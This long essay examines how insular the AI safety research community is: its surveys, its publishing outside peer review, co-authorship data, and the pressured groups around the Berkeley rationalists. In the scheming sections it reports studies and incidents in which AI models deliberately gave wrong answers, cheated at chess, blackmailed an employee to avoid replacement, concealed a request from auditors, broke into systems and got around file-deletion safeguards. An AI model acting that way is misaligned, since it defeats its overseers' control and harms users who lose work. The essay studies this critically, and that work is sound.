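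The experts' answers fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool that won't have goals of its own and that people can always switch off. The other expected advanced AI to act as an agent, with drives towards self-preservation and control. Experts in the first group tended to want AGI sooner and to think that people exaggerate the risks. Yet 77% of the whole sample agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

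Field also asked respondents how well they knew certain AI safety ideas. One was instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. Those who knew more about it were less likely to think that people overstate the risks, so Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity.

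That is possible, but the correlation was only −0.23, which means that familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in this belief. Causation could also run the other way, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. An experiment in the same survey suggests that it does. Field randomly assigned each respondent one of four short readings. Three warned about dangerous technology, including an excerpt by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI that didn't mention extinction. Opinions barely changed, and Field found no significant difference between the readings. But only 87 people reached this part of the survey, or about 22 per reading, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect, which a five-minute reading is unlikely to produce.

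The survey provides little evidence about safety researchers. They made up about 9% of the sample, at most ten people, and most came from a single fellowship in Cambridge, which also funded the study. Every average Field reports for them is a multiple of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven answered those questions.

### Selection, pressure or evidence

People in a group may agree because of selection, where those who already held a view joined and those who doubted it stayed away or left. They may also agree because of social pressure, if they could lose friends or a job by dissenting, or because they looked at the same evidence and found it convincing. Hiring for value alignment strengthens selection, and dependence on one funder adds to the social pressure.

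None of these surveys can measure selection reliably, because none recorded people's views before they joined and then tracked them, including those who left. The summit's guest list guaranteed that attendees would take existential risk seriously, so we can learn almost nothing from their agreement on that point. The link between engagement and concern about AI in the 2024 survey could run in either direction. People who worry about AI may become more involved, partly because there are jobs for them, or involvement may make people worry. AE Studio found no difference in how promising newer and longer-standing members considered work on AI risk, which is weak evidence against the idea that the community gradually converts people. But if doubters tend to leave, the long-standing members who remain would mostly take AI risk seriously even if the community had converted no one.

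AE Studio's pairs of questions come closest to testing social pressure. On several questions, people's own answers differed from what they took to be the community's view, which suggests that pressure hadn't brought everyone's private opinions into line. Pressure could still have stopped people from saying what they thought, but the gap doesn't establish this, since it would also appear if a few enthusiasts wrote most of the forum posts. A survey could ask members directly whether they had held back a disagreement in the past year, and from whom. Pedersen and Moss found that people who gave AI a high priority were less willing to defer to mainstream experts, which shows some independence from outsiders but not how much they defer to one another.

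Field's reading experiment is the only direct test of evidence, and it was too small and brief to settle much. If safety researchers are responding to real evidence, people with different training and employers should also move towards similar views as that evidence builds up, and some have. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026) surveyed 111 national security professionals, including current and former officials and military officers. According to the institute's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, most expected AGI-like systems within a few years, and over half thought the risk of a catastrophic loss of control was at or above the level they would accept.

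Shared housing in Berkeley can't easily explain these answers, but these professionals aren't a fully independent source. Of the respondents, 93% had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, so many had probably read the same writers as the safety researchers. The Institute for Security and Technology ran the project with support from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns about the dangers of advanced AI.

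### What has happened since

The dates for most of these forecasts haven't arrived yet. The five-year period in AE Studio's question about AGI ends in spring 2029. Someone who puts the risk of extinction by 2100 at 25% and someone who puts it at 1% would both have expected humanity to survive until the end of 2026.

Safety researchers do look right on the narrower question of whether existing methods could produce AGI. Only 27% of Field's experts agreed that they could, but the few safety researchers in the sample were much more inclined to agree than the academics. One respondent wrote that language models lacked the reasoning abilities "required to synthesise new knowledge". Those models have since improved enough to make that objection hard to defend. Safety researchers could still be wrong about catastrophe, because a person can expect powerful AI soon and also expect people to keep control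 of it.

The same progress casts doubt on the forecasts of alignment researchers in 2024, most of whom didn't expect AGI within five years. They mistakenly thought their colleagues had shorter timelines, and those shorter timelines look more plausible now than they did then. Even so, when the summit's attendees gave their forecasts in February 2026, only 22% put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 50% or higher.

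## Publishing outside peer review

Safety researchers learn what their colleagues think mainly by reading their published work. Much of it never goes through peer review, in which a journal or conference asks independent experts to check a paper before accepting it. Many researchers post preprints (papers that no referee has approved), write for LessWrong or the AI Alignment Forum, or publish on their company's blog. Readers then argue about the work in comment threads, where they do part of the checking that a referee would do. This could make the field faster and more candid than ordinary science, but it could also mean that only friends check each other's work.

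### Who can post on the Alignment Forum

The team behind LessWrong opened the Alignment Forum in 2018. Anyone can read it, but according to its *Welcome & FAQ!* (2021), only about 50 to 100 members can post and comment without review. A post by anyone else goes into a queue, and within three days the administrators either accept it or reject it with at least a sentence of explanation. In the meantime it appears on LessWrong, where any member can promote it to the forum.

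People usually become members of the AI Alignment Forum by writing good posts on LessWrong until several members are excited about them. Working on alignment for a living isn't enough to qualify. The founders thought that immediate publication and readers' votes would serve a young field better than a journal, and the FAQ calls this rating system a kind of "peer review". But voters may stop reading after two paragraphs, whereas a referee agrees to read the whole paper. Voters also choose themselves, while a journal editor can look for referees who don't know the author.

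One researcher complained in *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards* that they had applied three times and reached the forum's team only through a personal contact. A team member replied that the team treats applications as information for choosing whom to invite, and basically never invites anyone without a long record of work they think is good. This is a sensible way to protect quality, because members decide what others see. It also works much like hiring for value alignment, since existing members define good work and admit the people who produce it.

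### Why researchers skip the journals

The most common reason for skipping peer review is speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a non-profit that tests models for deception, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which in this field is "like three years in the rest of the world". Researchers who expect AGI within two years are even less willing to wait. Peer review in computer science is also often poor. Reviewers are overworked and unpaid, and so many have ChatGPT do their reviews that ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, publicly condemned the practice.

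These reasons apply to all of machine learning, where researchers routinely post preprints whatever they think of effective altruism. Adam Gleave, who founded the safety group FAR.AI, says people have usually seen a conference's big papers on Twitter before it starts. The movements' influence is easier to see in safety researchers' habit of writing for a forum and being content with readers they already know. *The role of academia in AI safety* traces this habit to the field's early days, when the community thought universities weren't ready to create a new field of research. Academics distrusted the field too, and Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of models at Harvard, compared their suspicion to what one feels about "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion".

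David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in academic venues and discussed their answers in *Publish or perish* (2023). They said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write machine-learning papers, and that they were busy and nobody wanted to. Krueger added, admittedly cynically, that staying out of journals creates a "moat", because newcomers have to talk to the existing researchers and nobody more skilled makes their work obsolete. Commenters pointed out that forum posts are free to read, unlike many journals, and that people who publish only on a forum risk having their ideas stolen. One commenter suggested that researchers exaggerate the effort involved because formatting papers and dealing with referees is boring, which seems more likely to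 me than a moat.

The thread also contains a good argument on each side. A commenter who had worked on alignment full-time for two years without a peer-reviewed paper thought that aiming for conferences could halve the useful work some projects produce. Another replied that publication is a public good. The author does most of the work while other people get most of the benefit, so researchers who consider only their own interests will publish too little. Researchers can also easily mistake their work for progress when a referee would have recognised it as a repeat. That seems right, but it supports writing clearly for outsiders more than waiting for referees, and the second commenter recommended starting with preprints.

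Company researchers have less choice about what they publish. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that there was "a much, much lower bar" for claims about how good AI will be than for claims about its downsides. This commercial pressure affects what readers see, whether or not the work goes through a journal.

Some of this criticism may be dated. In the comments under Transformer's article, one reader said that most MATS scholars now publish at a main conference, and that the UK's AI Security Institute had drawn in traditional academics with a £15 million grant programme. Another thought most of the critique was a few years out of date, because training programmes now recruit well beyond the two movements. Neither gave figures for where safety researchers publish, but thousands of safety papers have appeared at academic conferences, so plenty of the field's work is peer reviewed.

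### Rediscovered methods and the fashion for interpretability

Posts get very uneven attention in comment threads. The founders of the Alignment Journal, a new peer-reviewed venue for the field, say that a few online papers attract deep scrutiny while most get no deep expert review. An author whose post gets four friendly comments can't tell whether readers checked it and found it sound or didn't check it at all.

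Critics most often illustrate the drawbacks of skipping peer review with mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out a model's internal computations. Researchers in natural language processing, an older field that also studies language models, complained to Transformer that newcomers from AI safety don't engage with its conferences and so "reinvent" or "rediscover" its methods. A referee from that field would probably have mentioned the earlier work. A commenter on Krueger's post made the same complaint about LessWrong discussions that applied the mathematics of complex systems to language models as if the idea were new.

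The larger dispute is whether so many people should work on interpretability at all. Dan Hendrycks calls the recent surge "misguided" and attributes it to "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers". Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe joked in a 2024 paper that students need advisers, funders need people to fund, and "There is free pizza." Someone who supported teams at AI Safety Camp remembered a rush of interpretability projects in 2021, after OpenAI promoted attractive articles on the subject.

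Interpretability may be popular because many people see the same good reason to study it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) explain in *What Is AI Safety?* that many researchers think watching a model's behaviour can't provide strong enough guarantees, partly because a capable model might deceive its testers. Studying the model's internals is an obvious response. To show that interpretability was a fashion, critics would need evidence that people kept choosing it after the results disappointed them. Google DeepMind's decision in late 2025 to pull back from some of its interpretability work suggests that a large team can change course, though a student who depends on a grant and a mentor may find that harder.

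Referees might not have prevented any of this. Machine-learning conferences also follow fashions, and the Alignment Journal's founders complain that careful theoretical work does poorly there unless it improves a score on a popular benchmark.

### Who writes with whom

A group that mainly checks its own work would probably also write mainly with its own members. Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller tested a version of this in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, which measures how separate AI safety is from AI ethics, the study of harms such as bias, discrimination and loss of privacy. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and kept those containing at least one of 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking", or 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias". They then used a language model to remove papers about other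 subjects, which left 6,442.

Roytburg and Miller classified papers with only safety keywords as pure safety, papers with only ethics keywords as pure ethics, and the remaining 609 as mixed. They classified authors the same way, using all of each author's papers. They then linked co-authors in a network, leaving out anyone with only one paper.

Their main measure is homophily, the share of ties that connect people of the same group. For example, five safety researchers and five ethics researchers can form 45 pairs: 10 within safety, 10 within ethics and 25 across the two fields. If they chose co-authors at random, about 20 in 45 collaborations, or 44%, would stay within a field, so a homophily of 44% would show no preference for one's own group.

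Roytburg and Miller's co-authorship network included 1,233 authors who published only on AI safety and 1,003 who published only on AI ethics. They found that 83.1% of collaborations were between authors in the same group. Random mixing would give about 51%, and the difference is far too large to be chance.

However, that figure seems to leave out about half of the network, since 2,328 of its 4,564 authors were mixed. Safety authors had 73.5% of their ties within safety, and ethics authors had 68.2% of theirs within ethics. For every tie between the fields, this implies about 2.8 ties within safety and 2.1 within ethics, so 4.9 out of 5.9 ties, or 83%, are within a field. This calculation works only if every tie to a mixed author is ignored. Specialists do have most of their ties within their own field, but half of the regular authors aren't specialists by this test. The test is crude, though,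 because a single stray keyword can make an author mixed.

Roytburg and Miller also write in their abstract that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the fields, but their results rank authors, not papers. They traced the shortest chains of co-authors between safety researchers and ethics researchers, and found that 88.1% of these chains ran through the best-connected 5% of authors. They present this as a sign that the connection between the fields is fragile. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%. In most co-authorship networks, a few prolific people connect nearly everyone else, so there is very little to learn from this result about safety and ethics in particular.

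The gap was modest on a third measure. A chain of at most five steps connected 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled. Only 15.0% of ethics–ethics pairs had such a chain, so an ethics researcher was slightly more likely to be within five steps of a given safety researcher than of another ethics researcher.

None of this measures effective altruism, because the safety keywords include "jailbreaking", "explainability" and "distributional shift", which many engineers study without any interest in the movement. The sample also leaves out preprints and forum posts, where any habit of publishing only for friends would be strongest. Any two specialisms will look somewhat separate, because people write with colleagues who know the same subject. A comparison with the separation between computer vision and robotics, for example, would show whether 83.1% is unusual.

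Part of the gap comes from how researchers define the field. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that AI safety should mean all work aimed at preventing harm from AI, but find that safety researchers often treat bias and privacy as marginal. Under the broader definition, all 6,442 papers would be about safety, and *Mind the Gap!* would describe two specialisms within one field.

### The comparison with talking apes

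In July 2025 twelve researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute criticised the field's methods more directly. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compared research on "scheming", in which an AI secretly pursues goals that conflict with what people want from it, with the attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

The best-known of those apes was Washoe, a chimpanzee raised like a child by her trainers, who learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. Ape researchers at the time wrote down the most impressive moments without calculating how often such combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace hoped for similar success with a chimp called Nim, but he also recorded the sessions and counted the signs. The videos showed that the trainers were unconsciously prompting Nim. One of Nim's "sentences"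 was 16 signs long and consisted of repeated requests for an orange. After Terrace published these results, funders abandoned the field.

Summerfield and colleagues think that research on AI scheming relies too much on anecdotes, often lacks control conditions, has no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describes its results in exaggerated terms. They suggest more ordinary explanations for several well-known findings.

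| Reported behaviour | Detail of the experiment | Ordinary explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A model deliberately gave wrong answers | Its instructions told it to do so when a right answer might reveal dangerous information | It followed its instructions |
| Models cheated at chess | The definition of cheating included unexpected moves | Some of these were just bad moves |
| A model concealed an unethical request from auditors | The request was to write positive comments about the company's research | It didn't regard the request as unethical |
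| A model blackmailed an employee | The story ruled out other ways of reaching its goal | It went where the story led |

Summerfield and colleagues don't reject every result. In the chess study, OpenAI's o3 model tried to rewrite the positions on the board in 74% of games, and they accept that this was cheating. But they suspect that many results are alarming because of how they are presented. Suppose researchers tell a model to recommend one dessert and then mention that another is better. If the model wavers, nobody will be alarmed. Summerfield and colleagues argue that a model told both to finish its task and to shut itself down is in a formally equivalent position, yet its wavering is reported as resistance to being switched off.

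They also connect these habits to the community. A small, overlapping set of authors, all from a "tight-knit community" that expected AGI soon, had written most of the papers, which created a risk of groupthink. As far as they could tell, none of the main experimental papers had been through formal peer review. (Their own critique also came out as a preprint.)

Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* collected the reactions. David Sacks said the critique showed that the tests were "effectively designed to grab headlines", a stronger claim than Summerfield and colleagues made. They wanted better experiments because they took the risk seriously. Aengus Lynch, the lead author of Anthropic's blackmail study, explained that the team had kept closing off harmless options until blackmail was the best one left, to show people what the danger looks like. The model could still have accepted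 being replaced. Evan Hubinger, who also worked on the study, said the team had been open about the artificial set-up and shouldn't necessarily take the blame for how others reported it. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research felt unfairly "lumped in", since the critics had praised the controls in a paper Greenblatt led.

The force of the criticism depends on what each experiment is supposed to show. If a company says its model never blackmails anyone, one case of blackmail refutes the claim, however contrived the scenario. A claim about what models tend to do needs much more evidence, including a control condition and a count of how often the behaviour occurs. Problems arise when readers, or the researchers themselves, draw conclusions about what models tend to do from an experiment that only shows what a model can do.

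A close community is also unlikely to be the main cause. Harry Mayne, a doctoral researcher at Oxford, worked on a review of 445 AI evaluations across many subjects and found the same faults, including undefined concepts and claims that went beyond the evidence. Sören Mindermann, who co-wrote the blackmail study, wishes machine-learning researchers had more training in designing experiments. Groupthink could still explain why mistakes in this area tend towards alarm. One could test this by asking people outside the community to run the same experiments and comparing their interpretations.

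### What the incidents of 2026 settle

Researchers who study scheming in AI models have fared better than the ape researchers, who turned out to be wrong about apes. In 2026 AI companies disclosed that their own models had misbehaved outside fictional scenarios, in some cases by breaking into other organisations' computer systems during security tests. It is therefore no longer plausible that models misbehave only when a researcher gives them a role that calls for it.

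In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) accepted many of the criticisms of laboratory tests and looked for cases in ordinary users' exchanges with AI systems instead. They collected more than 183,000 posts on X sharing screenshots of, or links to, these exchanges, and counted 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026. In some, coding agents got around safeguards meant to stop them deleting files, and people lost important work. The monthly number of incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period, while posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7-fold, so growing interest in the subject probably doesn't explain the whole increase.

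These numbers still don't measure how often models scheme. People post the exchanges that shock them, and nobody knows how many uneventful ones took place. The use of AI agents may also have grown quickly during those months. Shaffer Shane and colleagues' count of "scheming-related" behaviour includes disobedience that isn't scheming because the model doesn't conceal it, such as ignoring an instruction and openly reporting having done so.

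The incidents therefore support the safety researchers' claim that AI models will sometimes pursue a goal in ways their users or developers have forbidden. They don't resolve the criticism of the research methods, because a weak experiment is still weak even if its conclusion turns out to be true. A company's account of an incident is itself an anecdote, even if a well-documented one. Someone deciding whether to release a model needs to know how often it misbehaves and under what conditions, which only controlled experiments or systematic monitoring can establish.

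The incidents weaken the suggestion of groupthink. If close friends had only talked one another into believing in a danger, that danger would have been unlikely to appear later.

### Attempts at reform

The most detailed proposal is the eight-principle code in Navaie's *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (July 2026). Researchers would register their hypotheses before running an experiment, report failures as well as successes, and match the strength of each claim to the evidence. They would also have to get an independent team to try to disprove any major safety claim. That rule addresses insularity most directly, given that none of the ten papers Navaie checked cited any outside verification.

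The requirements increase with the stakes. Someone exploring an early idea would mainly have to label conjectures and keep a list of uncertainties, while a company that used a result to justify releasing a model would have to follow all eight principles. Navaie also deals with the excuse that a result is too dangerous to share. Researchers could redact the sensitive parts, show them only to vetted outsiders or delay their release. A committee with at least one independent member would have to approve any restriction, and its members would sign a public record of the decision.

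Navaie hopes that journals, funders and laboratories will adopt the code as a sign of rigour, but recognises that the first to adopt it will be at a disadvantage, because a laboratory that waits for a hostile replication will publish after its rivals. So far Navaie has shown only that the scoring system is usable. In a trial on eight papers, agreement between scorers was 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

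The Alignment Journal has got further. In 2026 it announced its boards, began inviting selected papers and planned to open submissions to everyone in October. It will start with theoretical and conceptual work that deserves more scrutiny than a blog post gets but doesn't suit a machine-learning conference. The journal plans to pay its reviewers and credit them by name. It also plans to publish a short guide with each accepted paper, in which the reviewers explain what the paper contributes and where readers should be careful. It is too early to judge the quality of the reviews.

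Whether the journal makes the field less insular will depend on who reviews its papers. If the referees are people who already comment on the Alignment Forum, authors will get more careful readings, but from the same circle. The advisory board includes Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, alongside safety researchers from Google DeepMind and the AI Security Institute. *Mind the Gap!* goes further and recommends joint conference tracks with both technical and social scientists on the review panels.

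The reformers also disagree about what needs fixing. Navaie wants researchers to commit to their plans in advance, so that they can't report only the striking results. A journal can encourage this by accepting papers based on their experimental design, before anyone knows the outcome. Jess Riedel, one of the Alignment Journal's managing editors, thinks this is probably a low priority, because theoretical work suffers less from selective reporting than experimental psychology does. That argument is reasonable for proofs but much less convincing for scheming experiments, where critics complained that researchers picked out the most vivid transcripts.

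Some researchers have changed their methods without a code or journal requiring it. Summerfield and colleagues noticed that more papers on scheming were using control conditions and that some researchers had preregistered parts of their analysis. Before designing experiments, scientists at the AI Security Institute now write down their hypotheses about what a model can do and what it tends to do.

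## High-pressure groups around the Berkeley rationalists

A community that rarely lets outsiders check its work can leave members with no one to go to for help when work goes badly wrong for them. The best-known examples come from three groups around the Bay Area's rationalists: the staff and friends of MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a non-profit called Leverage Research, and the associates of Ziz LaSota, whom the press calls the Zizians. The accounts from MIRI, CFAR and Leverage describe secrecy and mental breakdown, while prosecutors have charged several of LaSota's associates with murder.

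### Jessica Taylor's account of MIRI

When Jessica Taylor joined MIRI in 2015, she had a higher-paying offer from Google. She thought AI alignment was probably much more important than anything she would do at Google, and she liked being around people who organised their lives around Yudkowsky's Sequences. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (Taylor, 2021), she still counts some of her research at MIRI as her best.

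The atmosphere changed in 2017, when MIRI's and CFAR's leaders came to expect human-level AI much sooner. According to Taylor, MIRI became so secretive that researchers weren't supposed to ask one another what they were working on, because someone with a secret project might have to admit that it existed. Instead, they were supposed to talk to an executive, who could introduce people working on similar problems. MIRI announced in 2018 that it would keep most new research private by default, so the secrecy itself isn't in dispute, but how it felt to people inside is harder to check.

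Taylor doubted that AGI was close. She writes that colleagues tried hard to change her mind and discouraged her from publishing a post about when it might arrive, arguing that open discussion among rationalists would bring it sooner. Someone in the community told her that disagreeing meant she thought she was better than Yudkowsky at judging how to reason. Taylor adds that Yudkowsky would reject this argument. It is an extreme form of deference, because a junior researcher has to prove she is cleverer than the leader before anyone will consider her reasons.

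In October 2017 Taylor had a psychotic break involving psychedelic drugs, which she had taken to try to fix several mental problems at once. She believed that she was evil and had destroyed parts of the world. She spent one to two weeks in a psychiatric hospital and was severely depressed for months. She knew of at least three other people close to MIRI and CFAR who went into psychiatric institutions, including at least one who had worked at MIRI for a significant time. Another man, who had attended several CFAR events, became paranoid, attacked a mental health worker and went to jail. Taylor also mentions two suicides in the Berkeley community, both connected with the group around LaSota.

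She links the secrecy to her illness. For over a year, people had encouraged her to take seriously the idea that a blog post about AI forecasts could help destroy the world, so she argues it was hardly surprising that she came to believe her own thoughts could destroy it. That is plausible, but delusions often draw their content from a person's surroundings even when those surroundings did not cause the illness.

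Nate Soares, who ran MIRI at the time, replied that he thought Taylor was truthfully reporting what she remembered. He was reluctant to criticise the post because he didn't want others to conclude that they couldn't complain in public without their former employer arguing with them. The replies about CFAR were less consistent. A pseudonymous commenter described a team that spent most of its time together and looked down on outsiders as "normies". A former employee answered that none of this matched their years at CFAR, when their ties to friends and family outside the movement had grown stronger.

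### Scott Alexander's competing explanation

Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who writes Astral Codex Ten, thought Taylor had left out the main cause. He commented under the post that she had belonged to a circle around Michael Vassar, a former head of MIRI who had become one of its harshest critics. According to Alexander, Vassar urged people to "jailbreak" themselves from a corrupt society through gruelling conversations and, at least sometimes, psychedelics, and this made them paranoid about MIRI and CFAR. Vassar disputed this. After the two talked, Alexander added a note saying they agreed that a cluster of related psychoses had occurred around 2017 in one part of the rationalists' social network, but disagreed about Vassar's role in it.

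Readers mostly sided with Alexander. In a follow-up that December, *Occupational Infohazards*, Taylor wrote that her post's score had fallen from above 200 to 61 since his comment, which had a score of 382. Yudkowsky was among those who called the omission misleading.

But the votes couldn't show who was right. Alexander was explaining what made Taylor ill, so her description of MIRI's secrecy could be accurate even if his explanation is correct. Both explanations could also be partly true, because someone whose employer forbids ordinary talk about work may be readier to believe a critic who calls that employer corrupt. Some of the thread was rumour, and one person named in it later returned to correct a claim about their private life.

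Much of this can no longer be checked. Taylor's hospital stay and MIRI's secrecy are well supported, but nobody outside the community has publicly investigated whether the secrecy contributed to the hospital stay.

### Leverage Research

Zoe Curzi's essay about working at Leverage, published in October 2021, prompted Taylor to write her post. LessWrong's readers discussed the essay under the heading *Zoe Curzi’s Experience with Leverage Research*. Geoff Anders founded Leverage in 2011, and it had early ties to effective altruism. He and his staff wanted to make the world much better by the most effective means they could find. They tried many projects but were best known for studying how people think, in the hope of making people more capable. For years they lived and worked in shared houses, first in Brooklyn and then in Oakland. The original organisation broke up in 2019.

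Curzi described lasting symptoms of trauma and an unofficial agreement among departing staff not to speak badly of the organisation. She wrote that it took her years to trust her own judgement again. She also described colleagues who feared that others had planted demons in their minds. Taylor, who had come across similar fears around MIRI and CFAR, suggests that they start from the ordinary fact that people pick up habits and ideas from one another without noticing. The other person sometimes intends this, and it is sometimes harmful. A group that constantly looks for such influences will find many, and if its members have few friends elsewhere, few people will tell them when they have gone too far.

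Leverage also had defenders. Its former head of operations, who writes as Cathleen, published a long account in December 2021 that describes people attempting something hard. *About Leverage Research*, a LessWrong page, reports a consensus that Leverage "at least caused some harm to members", but disagreement over what that means. Some people call the old Leverage a cult, while others think adults should be free to join a difficult experiment and get hurt by it. The second view is reasonable only if people know what they are agreeing to and can leave without losing their home. Staff who lived at work would have found it hard to leave.

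The successor organisation, which studies the early stages of scientific fields, separates work from personal life and communicates more with the public. Its managers presumably came to see the old arrangements as a mistake.

Many people had known about the problems for years. *Common knowledge about Leverage Research 1.0* said in 2021 that people in Leverage's circles knew the basic facts, but that nobody had set them out publicly in one place. Gossip can protect insiders from a risky employer, but newcomers and outside donors don't hear it. By 2021 Anders was looking for money in a different field, where potential funders might never have heard the stories.

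People who knew the organisations disagree about which was worse. Taylor thought Leverage had probably handled its strange ideas better than the circle around MIRI and CFAR, because its staff could discuss them fairly openly. Another commenter guessed that a typical American who watched both would be at least ten times more horrified by life on Leverage's psychology team in 2018–19 than by life at MIRI or CFAR.

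### The Zizians

LaSota moved to the Bay Area hoping to join the effective altruists and rationalists. She believed that the two halves of a person's brain could have different genders and conflicting values, and she promoted a form of sleep deprivation that was supposed to free the mind. Anna Salamon, one of CFAR's founders, tried to keep her out of a fellowship because of her strange beliefs and behaviour at earlier events, but a committee overruled Salamon. CFAR stopped inviting LaSota after more of its staff raised concerns.

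LaSota and her friends came to see MIRI and CFAR as corrupt. They accused the two organisations of discriminating against trans women, misusing donors' money and ignoring animals. No court has upheld these claims. In 2019 several of them wore masks and handed out pamphlets at a CFAR event. Someone called the police, who sent a SWAT team and arrested the protesters. Taylor heard that the caller had reported that they had a gun, but they didn't have one.

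Six people have since died in events that the authorities connect with the group. Two of the dead were its own associates.

| Place and date | What happened | Who faces charges | State of the case in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vallejo, California, November 2022 | The landlord Curtis Lind said a group stabbed him; he shot Emma Borhanian dead | Two alleged attackers, for murder | Trial due in January 2027 |
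| Chester Heights, Pennsylvania, 31 December 2022 | Someone shot Richard and Rita Zajko in their home | Their daughter, Michelle Zajko, for murder, burglary and conspiracy | Prosecutors filed charges in June 2026; she denies involvement |
| Vallejo, 17 January 2025 | Someone stabbed Lind to death | A 22-year-old data scientist, for murder | No conviction |
| Coventry, Vermont, 20 January 2025 | Border Patrol agent David Maland and Ophelia Bauckholt died in a shoot-out | Teresa Youngblut, for murder, with a possible death sentence | Pleaded not guilty; no trial yet |
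| Maryland, February 2025 | Police arrested three people after a landowner complained about parked box trucks | LaSota, Zajko and Daniel Blank, for trespassing and gun and drug offences | LaSota also faces a federal gun charge |

None of the murder charges had led to a conviction by late 2026. In the first Vallejo case, the two defendants are charged with murder over the death of a woman whom Lind shot, because California law can hold attackers responsible for a death their crime provokes. ABC News' *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings* (2026) does not list LaSota, whom the authorities call the group's leader, among those charged with murder. Her lawyers say she rejects the word "Zizian" and denies that she and her friends formed a cult. Fenton's *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution* (2026) reports that she has decided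 to represent herself in the federal gun case.

The evidence in two of the cases is disputed. The Pennsylvania prosecutor thinks Michelle Zajko didn't act alone, and isn't sure that she fired the gun. Barmann (2026) reports in *One of the Zizian Cult Members Has Now Been Charged* that the prosecutor also conceded there is no "smoking gun". Zajko has suggested in court filings that her father may have killed her mother and then himself.

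In Vermont, Youngblut's lawyers say that federal agents were trying to detain Youngblut and Bauckholt for "alien smuggling" even though the agents knew that Bauckholt, a German citizen, had a valid visa (Elder-Connors, *New court filing raises questions about lead-up to fatal shooting*, 2026). The defence has also questioned how accurate and forthright the officers' accounts are (Keays, *‘Substantial concerns’*, 2026). The case is moving slowly. A hearing in September was the first in over a year, and the judge was still worried about how long the lawyers were taking to share evidence (Keays, *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’*, 2026).

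Many commentators trace the violence to Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory. Roughly, it tells people to choose as if they were deciding what everyone who reasons as they do will choose. Blackmailers have no reason to threaten someone who is known never to give in, so on this theory it can be rational to refuse even when refusing is harmful to oneself. LaSota's circle reportedly took this to mean that they must fight any serious wrong, whatever the consequences. The original argument works only if the other side can predict the refusal and will back off because of it, and a landlord who is owed rent may go to court instead.

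The theory may explain why people escalated a quarrel, but nobody has shown that it caused a killing. Prosecutors allege that Lind was killed because he was due to testify against his alleged attackers.

### Secrecy, psychology and shared houses

MIRI's worry about helping reckless developers was reasonable, but keeping even the existence of projects secret also stops colleagues from asking whether the projects are any good. MIRI acknowledged in 2020 that its private research had largely failed, and Taylor doubts that this research ever matched MIRI's earlier published work. Outside critics might not have saved the research, but they could have recognised its weaknesses sooner.

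Secrecy also makes it harder to complain. Taylor points out that people who can't talk about the limits on their speech can't show anyone that those limits exist. Ordinary companies also have confidential projects, and many start-ups withhold information from their own engineers. But their employees usually risk a lawsuit for talking, while Taylor was told that talking openly about AI endangered the world. That warning is much harder to argue with, especially for someone who already worries a lot about doing wrong.

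CFAR taught a practice called debugging, in which one person asks questions to help another work through a personal problem. A frequent participant compared the debugger to a midwife, but conceded that the role can carry a lot of power when one of the two has higher status. At Leverage, staff practised psychology on each other as part of their research. Therapists generally avoid treating people they employ or live with, because a boss who knows an employee's worst fears can use them, even without meaning to. It also becomes easy to treat disagreement as a psychological problem, so an employee who thinks a plan is bad may end up searching their childhood for the reason they resist it.

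The groups varied most in their living arrangements. Leverage's staff shared houses, and LaSota's associates lived on boats and later in trailers and box trucks. Taylor's account of MIRI describes overlapping friendships rather than a shared household. People there could still go home, but their homes were often full of others from the same circle.

Each group also thought its work mattered to the whole world. When Taylor arrived at MIRI, she already knew that some people called it a cult because its members believed the future depended on a few people, including many of themselves. She replied, sensibly, that a few people doing unusual research have sometimes been very important. Fewer than a hundred people may have been working full-time on the dangers of AI in 2015, so each of them could plausibly have mattered a lot. Even if this belief is reasonable, it puts pressure on employees who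 hold it and makes it hard for them to take a holiday, let alone resign.

### Why these groups formed

Ozy Brennan, a rationalist, writes in *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, a 2025 article in *Asterisk*, that rationalists have produced "perhaps half a dozen" small groups with very strange beliefs, two of which ended up dealing with demons. Part of Brennan's explanation is that the Sequences seem to promise that readers can learn an art of better thinking, solve their problems with it and join the few people who will decide humanity's future. Some newcomers take this literally. They want a trustworthy authority who will improve their minds and give them a part in saving the world, and are disappointed to meet ordinary people with ordinary advice. A confident leader with a secret technique can then offer them the guidance and the role they were looking for.

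Brennan also uses the sociological idea of a "cultic milieu", a loose group of people who distrust authority, like knowing things that others don't, and are drawn to rejected ideas whether or not those ideas are true. Rationalists worried about AI early, when most experts ignored it, and that success may have made the next rejected idea seem more credible than it was.

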